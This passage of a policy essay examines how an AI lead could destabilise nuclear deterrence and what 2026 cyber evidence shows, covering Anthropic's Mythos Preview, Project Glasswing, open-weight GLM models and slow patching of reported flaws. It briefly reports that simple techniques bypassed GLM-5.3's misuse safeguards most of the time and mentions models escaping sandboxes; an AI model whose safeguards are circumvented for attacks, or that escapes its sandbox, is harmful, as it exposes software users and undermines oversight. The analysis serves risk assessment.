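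One likely reaction is launch on warning, a policy of firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead lands. It protects missiles in silos but leaves very little time to discover a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm a malfunction and reported it as one. Horowitz argues that governments confident in their second strike have little reason to take such risks or to let AI speed up nuclear decisions, while governments that doubt it have much more. He also expects people to overrate new technology for a time. During that time, a laggard could give up its safeguards out of fear of a capability that doesn't exist.

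Goldstein and Salib suggest that governments might go further by letting more officers order a launch, in case an attack killed the president, or by building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly stops them. Either step would make retaliation more certain, but would also make an accidental or unauthorised war more likely. Less drastic precautions carry risks too. Winter-Levy notes that launchers have more accidents when they drive faster.

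A laggard might also attack before its rival's advantage arrived. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether states would go to war to secure the benefits of artificial general intelligence or deny them to rivals. According to the newsletter Import AI, the findings suggest that the risk depends heavily on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. Uncertainty about the size and timing of the danger might make leaders feel they must act soon, or make them unwilling to take a great risk.

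Fear of a capped lead is much more likely to cause limited attacks than a deliberate nuclear war, though limited attacks can escalate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government rates losing its second strike as a loss of 100 and a nuclear war now as a loss of 80. If war would remove the danger of being disarmed, the government should prefer it only if it is more than 80% sure that it will otherwise be disarmed. But if attacking satellites or data centres would remove the same danger at an expected loss of 20, the government should attack them once it is more than 20% sure.

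The nuclear powers are already relying more on weapons and less on agreements. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Russian officials said they would keep to its limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes an American plan for much larger missile defences (Golden Dome), a Chinese missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, and France's decision to enlarge its arsenal. A government that feared an AI-enabled strike would find these developments harder to reverse, though AI is not the main cause of any of them.

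A treaty could limit interceptors, satellites or the computing power that states use for military research. Pimpale thinks that the leader has little reason to accept limits that help only the laggard, and that the laggard may not trust the leader to keep its promise. He suggests that the leader could put something valuable in escrow, such as older missile designs or AI models, which the laggard would receive if the leader broke the agreement. He still expects harsh terms for the laggard, because a leader whose advantage is growing can wait for a better deal. Capping the lead would make waiting much less valuable.

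## What a lead of months has meant in cybersecurity

Nobody has tried to disarm a nuclear power with AI, so judgements about that rest on forecasts, but cybersecurity offers better evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic had an AI model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, and about five months later a Chinese rival released a model of similar ability that anyone could download.

### Why better searching can help either side

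Attackers look for flaws they can use, and defenders look for flaws they can fix, so a better search tool helps both. A flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't is called a zero day. In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe asked which side gains more when both search harder. In their model, the number of zero days an attacker can expect to acquire is:

S = A × (N − D)/N

The defender's software has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. Each side finds a random selection, so the defender has also found a share D/N of the flaws the attacker found, and those are no longer zero days.

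Suppose the software has ten flaws. The table shows how many zero days the attacker can expect when the two sides search equally well, and when one side is a leader that finds three times as many flaws as the laggard, up to all ten.

| Flaws the laggard finds | Equal sides | Leader attacks | Leader defends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
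| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more zero days. Once each side finds over half of the flaws, more searching helps the defender, because it leaves fewer flaws that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. A threefold lead can therefore help an attacker greatly or not at all, depending on how thoroughly the laggard can search its own software.

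They find the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can mass its troops at a thinly held point on the border, but a defender with enough troops leaves no thin points. Missile defence probably works differently. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a defender can't cover the whole sky, so if both sides build more missiles, more of the attacker's get through. That would help a laggard that relies on nuclear retaliation.

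Among other simplifications, the software model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If automated tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the model predicts, because it will already have found most of what the attacker finds. The model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws. In practice, defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

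The model's most important limitation for 2026 is that it treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, although someone still has to repair it. If defenders repair only a share *f* of the flaws they find, the attacker's usable flaws become A × (1 − *f*D/N). Suppose both sides find all ten flaws and the defender repairs half of them. The attacker can then use five, twice the maximum in the original model when the two sides are equal. If defenders repair half or less of what they find, more searching by both sides never starts to favour the defender.

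### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company thought the software industry needed time to prepare, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

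Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The partners include Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Begins Project Glasswing to Hunt Software Flaws With AI*. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) later explained the reasoning in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They regarded Mythos Preview as the first AI model able to build a sophisticated cyberattack from start to finish by itself, and they expected other models to gain that ability soon. Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, and the partners used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

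Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival may have lasted only weeks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that the institute has seen, which came from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both in April. Outsiders can measure the lead over open-weight models much better than the lead over the nearest rival.

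### How long the lead lasted

AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws and analysing unfamiliar programs. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this test as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the lead had shortened. AISI gives the network test less weight because it has fewer such tests, and the simulated networks have no defenders who respond to the attack.

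The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 a few months later. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference is small enough to be chance. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards against misuse between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models.

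Barry estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, which puts the open model level with closed models that probably appeared before Mythos Preview. So GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview at building attacks while still trailing it across a wider range of cyber tasks.

The leader had also improved. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, which is better at finding flaws than its predecessors, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. The laggard reached the leader's old position within months but was still behind.

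*Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a Risky Business newsletter, went too far in June when it argued that open models were already making the restriction on Mythos pointless. AISI treats the gap as preparation time, and five months is long enough to repair a lot of software if the people responsible for it can work quickly.

### More flaws found, about the same share exploited

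Software companies and researchers record flaws in a public catalogue, where each gets a CVE number. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, and another count was 97,664 the next morning, according to KIberblick's German report *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

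The increase seems to have sped up during the year. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, counted 57,883 new records in the first eight months, or about 7,200 a month. If its method matches the November counts, people added about 16,000 a month in the months after that.

VulnCheck says that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If the total number of flaws doubled while that share stayed the same, the number exploited also roughly doubled, from about 670 to about 1,400. But Zero Day Clock warns against dividing exploited flaws by total flaws, because the total has grown partly through a rule change that lets more organisations issue CVE numbers. A steady share is therefore weak evidence about whether attackers are gaining or losing ground.

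In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reported in July that attackers had exploited about 1% of the flaws AI is known to have found, and quoted a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. But these figures mostly cover flaws that friendly researchers found and reported, since attackers have no reason to report the flaws they find with AI.

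Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, observed that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. But that is a short time, and an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private computers leaves no record with the model's developer.

Attackers move fast once a flaw becomes public. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In November, attackers began using flaws in OpenEMR, a widely used health-records program, within 24 hours of their publication (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). VulnCheck's decoy copies of the program recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days.

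A security fix can help an attacker because it shows where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from fixes that a browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

### Repair was slower than discovery

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, based on the ledger as of 2 November.

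| Status | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings not yet listed individually | 30,617 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Confirmed but not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Anthropic had therefore marked as fixed about 4% of the flaws it had reported. Garrity's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that between 8 September and 2 November the company added almost 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. At that rate, maintainers would need almost 50 years to clear the 4,866 reports.

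That rate is almost certainly misleading, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a newer figure: by the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed fixes for 629 of 5,087 flaws, or about 12%. The ledger also covers only open-source projects. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and fix in their own products. Nobody outside the programme can tell how many such fixes there have been.

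Anthropic says it fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These may have been easier or less serious than the issues in open-source software, but the contrast also suggests that staffing is part of the difficulty. Anthropic could assign its own staff to the work, while an open-source project may depend on a few volunteers.

Much of the delay comes before anyone writes a fix. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but its staff had checked only about 6,000 of them. It launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which moves the work to people who are already short of time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor.

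Amdahl's law applies here as it does to AI research. If it takes one day to find a flaw and nine days to check it, fix it and get the fix to users, making the search instantaneous with AI would only shorten the process from ten days to nine. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts see repair as the bottleneck. AI may partly relieve it by writing fixes, but organisations still have to test and install them.

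#### Finding the same flaws twice

Security researchers usually give software makers some time to fix a flaw before they publish it. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens Anthropic's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic explains that researchers set the old limits when two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, which now happens more often as models improve. The company will still allow more time for flaws that take longer to repair, such as those in critical infrastructure.

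In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find favours the defender. But it favours the attacker if nobody fixes the flaws, because an attacker with a similar AI model will probably find them too. If maintainers had fixed only 12% of the reported flaws when GLM-5.3 appeared, an attacker who rediscovered the other 88% could have used them.

The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. Searchers could be starting to run out of new flaws in the software they examine, at which point defenders should gain, according to the model. Or Anthropic could have labelled a backlog of duplicates in bulk. The number of new findings was still growing quickly, which suggests that searchers are far from finding everything.

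A shorter deadline pressures software makers to fix flaws faster, but attackers may also read about a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Whether the change helps defenders depends on how many more fixes it produces. A five-month lead used to cover one full 90-day period and part of a second. With a 30-day deadline for serious flaws, it covers five full periods.

### What a hostile leader might have done

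A flaw can be dealt with quickly when nobody depends on the broken system. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that a Mythos model had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, since no one had to update existing software. They could do this only because Anthropic told them, and a hostile developer could have kept quiet and let governments and companies adopt the scheme.

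The same is true of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave it to defenders, reported flaws to the people who could fix them, and didn't try to coerce anyone. The events of 2026 show how quickly a lead in cyber ability can shrink and how slowly people repair software, but not what a leader could achieve by attacking.

A secret stock of software flaws would lose value as other people found and fixed them. If a leader hoards 1,000 flaws and others remove 2% of the remaining flaws each month, about 900 are left after five months. At 20% a month, about 330 are left. Rediscovery is becoming more common, which raises the removal rate, but slow repair limits it. Judging by the repair figures, the hoard might last for much of a five-month lead, particularly in software with few maintainers.

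A leader that broke into many systems during its first few months could also keep access to some of them after its rival had equally good AI. In the attacks on health-records software, intruders stole passwords and installed programs designed to survive attempts to remove them. Fixing the software later closes the original way in but does not remove intruders who are already inside.

A hostile Anthropic would soon have met defenders with a comparable model, though, because GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview. A state that controlled all the leading developers in its country could deny its enemies that protection, and would have to worry mainly about foreign models that were some months behind. It could also tell only friendly companies about the flaws it found. Its rivals would still benefit from fixes to widely used products such as Windows, but would get no such help with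 software that only they use.

Breaking into a rival's networks is also far from controlling the rival. The victim can disconnect important systems, restore others from backups and retaliate by other means, and a nuclear power's launch systems are probably much harder to reach than a hospital's records. The attacks might still do enormous damage to electricity, banking or communications. The events of 2026 provide no evidence about how much damage a government would accept before it gave in, which is a political question.
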